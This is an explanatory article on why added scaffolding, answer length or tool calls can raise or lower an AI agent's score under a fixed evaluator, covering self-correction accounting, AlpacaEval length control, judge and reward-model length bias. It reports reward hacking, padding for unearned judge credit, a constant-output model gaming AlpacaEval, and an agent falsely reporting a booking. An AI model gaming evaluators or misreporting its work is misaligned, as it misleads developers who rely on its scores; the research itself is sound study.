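# Why extra scaffolding, length or tooling can lower an AI agent's reward under a fixed evaluator

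## Agents, scaffolds and the evaluators that score them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to finish a task over several steps. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, turns some of that text into actions, feeds the results back to the model and decides when to stop. Developers keep adding to the scaffold, with more tools, longer instructions, memory, steps for planning and checking the work, and further agents. To see whether an addition helps, they run the agent on a set of tasks and use an automatic procedure, the evaluator, to score the results. When developers train a model by reinforcement learning, a score of the same kind serves as the reward.

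Many additions to an agent raise its score. Others lower it, even though the model, tasks and evaluator stay the same, and some raise it without improving the work.

### What a scaffold contains

Suppose a customer asks a shop to refund an $80 order. A model can write a polite reply, but to pay the refund it needs access to the order records and a way to trigger a payment. The scaffold provides both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" to mean the tools together with the code that combines them with the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides it into six parts. For the refund agent, these would be the form in which the model receives the order record, the choice of what goes into its context (the text it can read at one time), the loop that decides whether to take another step, the refund and e-mail tools,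 the stored notes and files, and any check or approval before the payment.

Scaffolds vary widely in size. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes a small one, mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single tool, the bash command line, and does not manage the context. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, adds separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, along with a long system prompt (standing instructions that precede the task), and it automatically shortens the history when it grows too long.

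An agent's score therefore measures the scaffold and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that hands out tasks and collects grades, which is one reason to call the agent's side a scaffold rather than a harness.

### Scoring one refund in several ways

An evaluator can look at the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and did, or at the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. An agent can report at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

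*Unit tests* are small programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the right answer. If the shop asks the agent to write the function that calculates refunds, one test checks that the function returns 80 for an $80 order that came back after ten days, and another checks that it returns 0 for an order past the deadline. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software problems, a solution counts only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. The pass rate is the share of tasks whose result the evaluator accepts.

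A *final-state check* reads the database after the agent has stopped to see, for example, whether the ticket is marked resolved and the refund has gone through. Tone and length don't affect the score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested this on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The official scorer gave a replayed successful run 1.0. When they corrupted what the run wrote to the database but left its form intact, the score dropped to 0.0.

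A *rubric* is a list of criteria. Anthropic gives the example of a refund for a frustrated customer, where the criteria are empathy, a clear explanation and a reply based on the shop's actual policy. A database query can't check whether a reply showed empathy, so developers usually give the rubric to a *model judge*, a language model prompted to grade one output or compare two. Because a judge can assess almost anything in a transcript, features that have little to do with the refund can also affect its grade, and judges often favour long answers.

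A *reward model* also reads text, but it has learned its standard from data: pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred. It outputs a single number, and in the usual Bradley–Terry form the difference between two numbers gives a probability,

P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Under this model, people would choose a support reply that scores two units above another about 88% of the time. Training uses the score directly as the reward. The score reflects how the reply reads, not where the money went, unless the developers also supply the database.

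Real evaluators mix these kinds. Anthropic's refund example combines the rubric and the state check with three required tool calls (verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100, send a confirmation) and a limit of ten turns. If every part must pass, an agent that pays the right refund on its eleventh turn fails. Evaluators can also reject good work. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

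### What a fixed evaluator allows one to infer

Zhang and colleagues write a score as S(m, c, j), where m is the model, c the scaffold and j the evaluator. A leaderboard that lists many models under one scaffold and one evaluator reports how S changes with m. The effect of an added component is a different comparison,

S(m, c₁, j) − S(m, c₀, j),

with the model and the evaluator unchanged and only the scaffold going from c₀ to c₁. If j had changed too, say because the developers rewrote the rubric when they added the planning step, nobody could tell whether the agent or the yardstick had moved. A fixed evaluator, one that stays the same while the agent changes, removes that doubt. The most informative choice for c₀ is often a simplicity baseline: the plainest agent that can attempt the task, under the same evaluator and the same budget.

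A difference in score can still be due to chance, because models do not act identically twice. It needs to be compared with the variation between repeated runs of the same model and scaffold on the same tasks. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the scores from ten runs of one unchanged set-up on SWE-bench Verified varied by up to 6 percentage points, so a 2-point gain from a single run of each set-up is weak evidence that one is better.

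Even when a scaffold's effect on one model is well above the noise, it may not hold for another model. *MedicalHarness* (2026) analyzed 8,025 runs on medical tasks and attributed 58% of the variance in outcomes to the model, 18% to run-to-run variation, 12% to the scaffold and another 12% to the interaction between model and scaffold, meaning that the scaffold's effect differed in size or sign between models. On τ-bench, Zhang and colleagues changed only the scaffold setting and moved one model's reward by as much as 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold and came last of three models under another. They ran each combination once on 15 tasks, and the noise was about as large as the 0.267 change, so the result is better evidence that such changes can happen than of how often they do.

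The scaffold's effect on model rankings also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agree when ranking the same models, and found values from 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. On OnlineMind2Web, changing only the scaffold can substantially change the ranking.

Holding j fixed makes two scores comparable with each other, but j may still measure the wrong thing, so both scores may be wrong about the refund.

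### Reward hacking and lost reward

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the intended task better. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r* for what the developers want and r̃ for the proxy used in training. Hacking occurs when optimisation shifts a model towards outputs with a high r̃ and a worse r*. They connect it with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people turn it into a target. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) summarises a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is unhackable only if raising it can never lower the true reward. Both papers' definitions involve a loss of true reward. The looser definition in the opening sentence is more practical for scaffolds, because a padded answer can gain points while the quality of the underlying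 work stays the same.

Adding a planning step can lower an agent's score by filling the context with text of little use, leading the model away from a correct solution, or making the agent hit its turn limit. Such a drop usually doesn't involve exploitation of the evaluator, which may have measured the harm accurately.

Structure that raised an agent's score under the evaluator used during development can bring only disadvantages under the next one. Suppose the refund agent gets a new component that sends the customer a long, courteous summary after every action. Under a judge that favours length, the grade may go up. The state check gives the same result as before, but the extra messages may push the agent past the ten-turn limit and turn a pass into a failure.

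Agents and developers can optimize against a fixed evaluator. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that each failure, error trace and benchmark score reveals more of what the evaluator rewards, and that agents go through such rounds far faster than people do. Developers run the same search by hand when they keep whichever change raised the score. Keeping the evaluator fixed therefore makes the first comparison clean but makes comparisons less trustworthy after several hundred.

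### Four parts of a change in score

One line of accounting keeps these effects apart:

**change in score = real help − interference − explicit penalties + unearned credit**

Real help is work that the agent previously got wrong and now gets right, such as refunding the correct amount because a tool lets it look up the shop's policy. Interference is when an added component makes the model fail at work it would otherwise have got right, such as when it rechecks a valid refund and withdraws it. Explicit penalties are deductions that the evaluator's designers deliberately included for turns, tokens or forbidden tool calls. Unearned credit is the part of the score that comes from form, length or self-report rather than correct work, such as a better grade for a closing message about a refund that never reached the database.

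For tasks that are either right or wrong, the line holds exactly, provided someone can establish correctness separately from the score. The score is q − π + u, where q is 1 if the work is right and 0 if it is wrong, π is the penalty, and u is whatever else the evaluator adds. The average change in q is the share of tasks that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong, and these shares are the first two terms. The last term can be negative because an evaluator can withhold credit for good work, as happened with the flight booking. Few experiments measure all four terms. Most report the total, so the reader has to judge from the experiment's design which terms could have changed.

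Some cases are hard to classify. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two scaffolds gave the agent a different version of Node from the one the grader used. In 13 trials, the agent rebuilt a software module with its own version, and the grader then crashed. These losses could count as interference, because the result did not run where it had to, or as credit wrongly withheld, because the repair may have been sound.

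Separating help from unearned credit can also change how a whole result is interpreted. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) examined what happens when small and mid-sized models critique and revise their own answers. It separated questions where the answer-reading program could extract an answer both before and after revision from questions where it failed at least one of those times. The change in the first group was small and steady. Nearly all of the swing between an apparent gain and an apparent loss came from the second group, because of whether the program could find an answer.

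### When a checking step pays for itself

A common addition is a step in which the model checks its finished answer and revises it. Suppose the model is right on a share p of tasks, and that the step breaks a share b of the right answers and repairs a share r of the wrong ones. Afterwards the model is right on

p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)r.

The change is (1 − p)r − pb: real help minus interference, with no penalties and no unearned credit. It is positive only if

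p < r / (r + b).

In an invented example, an extra step has a 5% chance of breaking a right answer (b = 0.05) and a 20% chance of repairing a wrong one (r = 0.20). The break-even point is 80% accuracy, so the step helps models below that level and hurts models above it. Over 100 tasks, a model at 60% loses on average 3 of its 60 right answers and repairs 8 of its 40 wrong ones, which raises it to 65%. A model at 90% loses 4.5 right answers on average and repairs only 2 of its 10 wrong ones, so it falls to 87.5%, even though the step is four times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to break a right one.

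Repeating the step lowers the better model's accuracy further. If b and r stay the same in every round, it falls from 87.5% to 85.6% and continues towards 80%, while the weaker model's accuracy rises towards the same limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this limit, r/(r + b), for repeated self-correction on a single question.

The formula itself is older. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) stated it in terms of the share of right answers a model keeps and the share of wrong ones it fixes, and measured both for eleven models. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) applied the same accounting to any added model call, including one where a model solves a problem again when given another model's worked solution. The break-even points below follow from their figures.

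| Case | Right before | b | r | Break-even | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented weaker model | 60% | 5% | 20% | 80% | 65% |
| Invented stronger model | 90% | 5% | 20% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Llama3-8B revises its school maths answers (Yang and colleagues) | 71.0% | 8.3% | 44.9% | 84% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, same task (Yang and colleagues) | 93.6% | 3.2% | 23.9% | 88% | 92.1% |
| Mistral sees Llama 3.2's arithmetic solutions (Reitich) | 34.6% | 5.8% | 80.4% | 93% | 85.2% |
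| Llama 3.2 sees Mistral's arithmetic solutions (Reitich) | 83.8% | 27.2% | 39.5% | 59% | 67.4% |

GPT-4 Turbo lost accuracy even though it broke a smaller share of its right answers than Llama3-8B did, because it started above its break-even point. Reitich shows that to break even, a model's repair rate must be three times its breakage rate at 75% accuracy and nineteen times at 95%. This is one reason minimal scaffolds can suit stronger models, as they suited the two frontier models in *SWE-Serve* (2026).

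Losses of this kind are common. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models reconsider their answers with no new information. Accuracy fell for 20 of the 28 models tested on yes-or-no reading questions and for 10 of the 28 tested on school mathematics. Near the break-even point, the effect can be too small to detect. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), where a user challenges the model's answer, OLMo-2 7B was at 76.6%, close to its break-even of 74.2%, and its estimated change was −1.2 points, with an interval from −4.8 to +2.4.

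The invented example assumes that b and r do not depend on the model, which the table already contradicts. The direction of the dependence is less clear. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's, and suggests that better models make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to repair. In that case r falls as p rises, and the step suits strong models even less than the example implies. But in *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use with detailed feedback on each violation, one of the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6, had the highest repair rate, 65%, compared with 19% for OpenAI's o3. Frontier models also still damage sound work. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tracked documents through repeated edits and found that, by the twentieth round, most runs of every model except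 Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one sudden drop of 10 points or more.

The wording of the step also changes both rates. When Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B to look for faults, r rose from 29% to 49% on average over three tasks, but b rose from 9% to 32%. The break-even point fell from about 76% to 60%.

The material a model is given may matter more than the wording. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and its own program, and 100 when it also saw an artifact that another model had written to help. Evidence about the task itself can reduce the damage. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), models that corrected their own speech transcripts from the text alone damaged 12.8% to 31.9% of the error-free drafts. When they could also consult the audio, they damaged 1.0% to 2.6%,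 though they also repaired slightly fewer of the real mistakes.

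## Long answers under a language-model judge: AlpacaEval

Adding one sentence to a model's prompt, such as a request to be brief or thorough, once moved its score by more than 40 percentage points on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares chat answers. AlpacaEval tests single answers rather than agents, which makes it easier to study length apart from tools and planning. Its maintainers later added a statistical correction for length. Researchers disagree about how much of the credit it removes was undeserved, and newer judges often give padded answers lower scores.

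### How AlpacaEval computes a win rate

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions like those people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford. The model under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo reads both answers in random order and returns the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

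A model compared with itself scores 50%, and if one model wins 70% of the time against another, the other wins 30%. The calculation uses no answer key, so any unearned credit the judge gives counts toward the score.

The designers randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because people had shown a similar preference for longer answers in the data the designers analysed. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that this became a problem when the benchmark became a public leaderboard, because developers could then exploit the judge's preference for length in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

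### Concise and verbose versions of the same model

To measure the effect, Dubois and colleagues ran several models with the ordinary prompt, one with the added line "Answer with as much detail as possible", and one that asked for concise answers containing all the necessary information. Each table cell gives the win rate in percent without the length correction, followed by an arrow and the win rate with it.

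| Model | Concise | Ordinary | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo is the clearest case because it is also the baseline. Its concise and verbose versions were compared with its own ordinary answers, so differences in knowledge can't explain why the win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. The extra line in the prompt could also change a ranking. Claude 2.1 was behind Mixtral with the ordinary prompt, but its verbose version scored 6 points higher than Mixtral's ordinary one.

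In the notation S(m, c, j), the only change here was one sentence in c. The uncorrected figures show the total effect of that change, but they can't separate real help, such as a useful example that the short answer left out, from credit for length alone.

### Removing length by regression

The length-controlled version asks what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Nobody can observe that directly, so Dubois and colleagues estimate it in two steps. The first is to fit a logistic regression to the judge's recorded preferences:

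P(judge prefers m to b on x) = logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ]

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), is the same one that turns reward differences into probabilities in the Bradley–Terry form. Its argument has three terms:

- θₘ − θ_b is the general advantage of the tested model m over the baseline b.
- φ · tanh(Δ/s) is the effect of length. Δ is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the strength of the judge's reaction to length for this pair of models. The tanh function flattens out, so each further paragraph adds less than the one before.
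- (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ allows for the instruction x. A baseline that is strong at coding, for instance, is harder to beat on a coding question.

The second step is to set the length term to zero, recompute the probability for every instruction and average the results, which gives the length-controlled win rate.

In an invented example, two models are equally good, so the first and third terms are zero, and φ is 0.8. When the tested model's answer is longer by one standard deviation, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the judge has a 65% chance of preferring the longer answer. At two standard deviations, the chance rises to only 68%. Without the length term, it is 50%, as it should be for equal models.

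The equation keeps the properties that made the raw score easy to read. A model still scores 50% against itself, and two models' win rates against each other still add up to 100%, because swapping the models flips the sign of every term. The instruction difficulties γₓ come from one joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard. The other coefficients are fitted separately for each model, so adding a new model does not change the existing scores.

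For GPT-4 Turbo, the correction cut the gap between the concise and verbose versions from 41.4 points to 9.7. For Mixtral, the gap almost vanished. The correction raised all the weaker models' scores, but the gap in points barely shrank for Claude 2.1, from 15.2 to 12.1, and grew slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The improvement is clearer in relative terms. Claude's verbose score was 2.7 times its concise score before the correction and 1.7 times afterwards. Dubois and colleagues also measure the spread across the three prompts in relative terms, and report that it fell from 25% to 10%.

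They also compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Over the 38 models on both, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The increase had a p-value of 0.07, so it is suggestive rather than conclusive. The changes in individual models' ranks fit the explanation. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, climbed 20 places. A fine-tuned version of the open model Mistral, which wrote about 28% more than the baseline, dropped eight places.

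The regression infers the effect of length from correlations, so a developer can game it. If a model's bad answers are also its short ones, the fit may attribute their losses to length and correct for them. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and leaving intact only strong ones of about the baseline's length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-corrected rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a mild penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

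A model can also raise its win rate by means other than length. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reported a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% for a model that gave the same uninformative output to every instruction.

### Longer answers may contain more

Setting the length term to zero treats everything that comes with length as a distortion. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) object to this in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They divide the quality a judge perceives into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers things like correctness, consistency and freedom from toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They estimate it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer could not be predicted from the instruction.

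Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects an answer's win rate mainly through the information it adds. When the same answer was pasted three times, the repeated version won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also did much worse than the originals. But GPT-4's win rate went up when the prompt simply asked for a comprehensive answer.

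That conclusion is partly built into their definition of information mass as the part of quality that depends on length. In other evidence from the same period, long answers get credit they don't seem to deserve. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment by Chiang and Lee on trivial questions whose text already contained the answer. GPT-4, acting as the judge, tended to prefer the long answer even when it was wrong and the short one was right.

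Hu and colleagues' remedy, AdapAlpaca, changes the reference answers instead of the score. They had GPT-4 write five sets of references, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge then compares each tested answer with the reference from the same range. To check the method, they asked people to make the same comparisons on GPT-4 answers written under three prompts. The third prompt asked for detail, relevance and logic together.

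| Prompt | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched lengths | Judge, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

On the ordinary benchmark, the raw judge was always within about 5 points of the human raters, while the length-controlled figure for concise answers was 24 points too high. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence against the correction. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the raters saw answers of unequal length, while the correction estimates the result if the lengths were equal. The human figures for matched lengths are a better comparison, although they involve different reference texts. Compared with those, the corrected figures were 6 points too high for the concise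 answers, about right for the detailed ones and almost 10 points too low for the third prompt. This is what one would expect if the correction removed some credit for real help along with the unearned credit.

Correcting for length can still improve a leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues ranked different models, each writing in its usual style, and found that the corrected order was closer to the one based on Chatbot Arena votes. Hu and colleagues looked at one model writing in several styles, and at the size of the win rate rather than the order. A developer testing whether a longer prompt has helped is also comparing one model's outputs, and can't tell from the raw or corrected score without some check on content.

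Length-matched references can also show how much of a gain depends on length. Hu and colleagues compared the open TÜLU 2 models before and after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which made their replies longer. The largest model gained 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 on AdapAlpaca, which uses length-matched references. The smallest gained 4.7 and 3.2. Most of the improvement remained at equal length, but the smallest model lost about a third of its gain.

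### Padding can gain or lose depending on the judge

AlpacaEval's judge dates from 2023. To test newer judges, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) uses two sets of answer pairs. For the first, a model wrote short answers to 50 questions, averaging 64 words, and then expanded versions averaging 178 words, which were supposed to elaborate without adding new facts. A judge that ignores length should call these pairs a tie. For the second set, of 25 pairs, Soumik cut thorough answers of about 485 words to roughly 40% of their length, stopping at the end of a sentence, so the longer answer in each pair is more complete.

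Interpreting the judge's choices requires both sets of pairs. The expanded pairs help to tell whether a judge that picks the full answer over the truncated one is responding to completeness or only to length. The truncated pairs show whether a judge that picks the short answer over the expanded one is penalizing filler or length in general.

The score for the expanded pairs is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so a judge that always chose the longer answer would score +1. Three of the five judges favoured the longer answers: Llama 3.3-70B (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24). GPT-4o was near neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answers at −0.12. On the truncated pairs, all five chose the complete answer between 88% and 100% of the time, so Claude's lean was not a general preference for short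 texts.

With 50 pairs, Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six verdicts and GPT-4o's −0.04 is a net difference of two, so neither is firm evidence of a preference. The gap between these two judges and the Llama and Gemini Pro judges is much larger. Some of the filler may also have been useful to a reader, in which case preferring it is not entirely a mistake.

The judges' lean also depended on their instructions. When Soumik asked them to reason step by step, GPT-4o's lean went from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. With a rubric added and each pair shown in both orders, the figures were +0.28 and +0.14. Keeping an evaluator fixed therefore means fixing the judge's prompt as well as its model.

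These runs took place between April and June 2025. A newer test, in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), shows why earlier tests could miss a penalty for padding. It uses maths and science questions with two correct answers each, one clearer than the other. A language model padded an answer with sentences that were on topic but redundant. In one example, three plain sentences about the price of a pen grew into a paragraph ending "it can be firmly concluded that the pen costs exactly $1."

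When the worse answer is padded, a judge biased toward padding may switch to it, which exposes the bias. A judge biased against padding keeps choosing the better answer and looks robust. That bias shows up only when the better answer is padded. CALM, the earlier benchmark that Lukassen and colleagues built on, had padded only the worse answer, so they also ran a version that padded the better one.

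All five judges from 2026 marked the padded answer down: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. For each of them, padding the better answer changed at least 5 more verdicts per 100 than resending the same prompt did. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older judge in the same test, rewarded padding. The instructions told every judge not to let length influence its evaluation.

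Lukassen and colleagues count this penalty for padding as a bias, but it may often be justified. The better answers in these pairs were better because they were clearer, and padding makes an answer less clear, so some of the changed verdicts could be right. The result also doesn't prove that judges in general have reversed since 2025, because Soumik's filler was elaboration rather than repetition, and his pairs had no better answer to begin with. Still, both studies used Gemini judges, and the newer one no longer rewarded extra words of this kind.

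In the regression, the same padding can raise or lower an answer's chance of winning, depending on the sign of φ. If two answers are otherwise equal and one is a standard deviation longer, the longer one has a 65% chance of winning when φ is +0.8 and a 44% chance when φ is −0.3. φ reflects how much weight the judge gives to an appearance of thoroughness compared with the effort of reading more. AlpacaEval averages probabilities rather than counting wins, so even a length preference too weak to change any verdict affects the score.

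### Length in ordinary comparisons

Padding tests isolate filler, but most long answers that a judge scores are long for several reasons at once. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) collects human preferences in seven languages, so judges and people can be compared on the same pairs of ordinary answers. Twelve judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons on average, and people chose it in 60.2%. A judge that picks the longer answer 60% of the time may therefore only be agreeing with people.

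The judges' excess preference for longer answers depended on how much the lengths differed. On overall quality, judges and people favoured the longer answer equally often when the lengths differed by less than a quarter. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges favoured it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. The gap also varied by criterion, from 1.4 points for relevance to 6.5 for naturalness. Content varies with length in these pairs, so the figures do not show that length alone caused the difference. Only one annotator labelled each comparison before a review.

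In a much larger test, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found almost no relationship between the difference in length and the verdict. Their paper, *Reliability without Validity*, covers 21 judges on MT-Bench, an older set of chat comparisons, and every correlation was below 0.011. They contrast this with the strong length effects reported in 2023, but limit the finding to the single judging rubric they used. An overall correlation near zero can also result from opposite effects cancelling out. If a judge rewards added information and marks down filler, it may appear neutral across a mixture of the two, but it would still change the score of a scaffold that adds only one of them.

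There is less evidence for agents. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) had language models handle customer complaints over several turns and counted every word the agent wrote. When the agent's model and the complaint were held constant, longer replies did not earn higher scores from the model judges. They did worst on interactional justice, which concerns how the agent treats the customer. Under judges like these, the refund agent's courteous summaries would not raise its score and might lower it.

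### Controlling the answers instead of the score

Instead of correcting a score afterwards, researchers can make the answers equally long before the judge sees them. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Four open-weight models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four judges compared the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the pairs in which the judge reached a decision, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers.

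The models often missed the length they were asked for. The target was a tenth of the article's length, and the share of first drafts that came within 10% of it ranged from 60% for one model to 7% for another. Zarei and colleagues therefore had a program report each summary's word count, the target and the difference, and the model rewrote the summary until it fitted, with a limit of 100 attempts. Only 4 of the 800 summaries reached the limit. The average difference in length between winning and losing summaries shrank to about one word, and the longer summary now won 57% of the decided pairs.

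Some of the original 74% may have been deserved, because 14 more words in a summary can hold another fact. Without a human comparison, we can't tell how much. The budget avoids this question by giving every summary the same room, so the result depends on how the model uses it. It suits tasks where a sensible length is known in advance, which is less often true of open questions.

Length can also be measured separately, without a judge. Borisov and colleagues collected 304 prompts for which a short reply is sufficient, such as a question about a capital city or a request for a single shell command. They wrote the shortest adequate answer to each and counted how many extra characters each model produced. The typical excess varied about tenfold across 76 models. This count doesn't measure correctness, but reporting it next to a win rate shows whether a gain came with a jump in length.

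Even when two answers are equally long, other surface features can affect the verdict. In the summaries, position became the main problem. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the two texts reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Formatting can matter even more. Soumik showed the judges the same content as plain prose and as markdown with headings, lists and bold type. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time, though they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. A scaffold that imposes a report template can therefore gain favor with most of these judges without adding content. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging.

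## Training with rewards that favour length, tool calls or sub-agents

In reinforcement learning, a judge that overrates padded answers changes the model itself, whereas on a leaderboard it only distorts the results. The training program samples answers, scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of steps. Over those steps, a slight preference for length can train the model to write long answers habitually. A small bonus for calling tools, or for starting sub-agents that each take on part of a task, can lead to calls and sub-agents that contribute nothing.

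### Length in early training from human feedback

Early chat models usually wrote longer answers after developers trained them with reward models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the rise in reward came from this added length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on general questions that need long answers (WebGPT), technical questions from Stack Exchange, and conversations. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange, and from 59 to 94 in conversations.

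Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from before and after training into 20-token length bins and compared rewards within each bin, where length hardly varies. Gains within bins made up 53.4% of the total gain on Stack Exchange, 27.2% in the conversations and only 2.0% on WebGPT. The WebGPT figure is rough because few answers from before training were as long as the later ones. The share was 15.1% in a variant that kept the model closer to its starting point and its answers shorter.

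They then replaced the reward model with a formula that considers nothing but length,

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target such as 156 tokens. Models trained this way beat their untrained versions in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% in conversations. The learned reward models had achieved 58%, 58% and 63%. Model judges decided these comparisons, so some of the wins may be unearned credit. But the judges weren't simply choosing the longer text. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the untrained WebGPT model, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the length-trained model won 56% with 118 tokens. They suspect that the training term that keeps a model close to its starting point ruled out repetitive filler, so the model had to add descriptive detail to reach the target.

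The early remedies often failed. With a length penalty added to the reward, training failed to converge in two of the three settings. It converged in the conversation setting, where replies shrank from 94 to 72 tokens but won only 44% of comparisons with the ordinary trained model's replies. Another remedy balanced the preference data so that long answers did not win more often. On WebGPT this removed the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting the preferred answer fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing, so it had apparently learned very little apart from length.

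### Newer reward models can mark down long answers

Developers have since curated preference data to stop reward models from favouring length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. For each school maths question, they used a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a version of the correct one expanded to about 477 words. Accuracy here is how often the reward model scores the correct answer above the wrong one. If length made no difference, accuracy would be the same for both correct versions.

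Their correction works inside the reward model. Before it outputs a score, the model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues averaged h over expanded answers and over concise ones, and took the difference between the averages as the direction p that stands for length, scaled to size one. They then removed whatever part of h lies along p:

h′ = h − (p · h) p.

The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the correction.

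| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones of about the same length. It scored 83.7% on verbose answers because it favoured length and the longer answers happened to be correct. The correction removed that bias. The four newer models lost 7 to 25 points when the correct answer was verbose. AllenAI's model chose a short incorrect answer over a long correct one almost half the time, so an agent trained with it could lose reward for explaining a correct solution in full.

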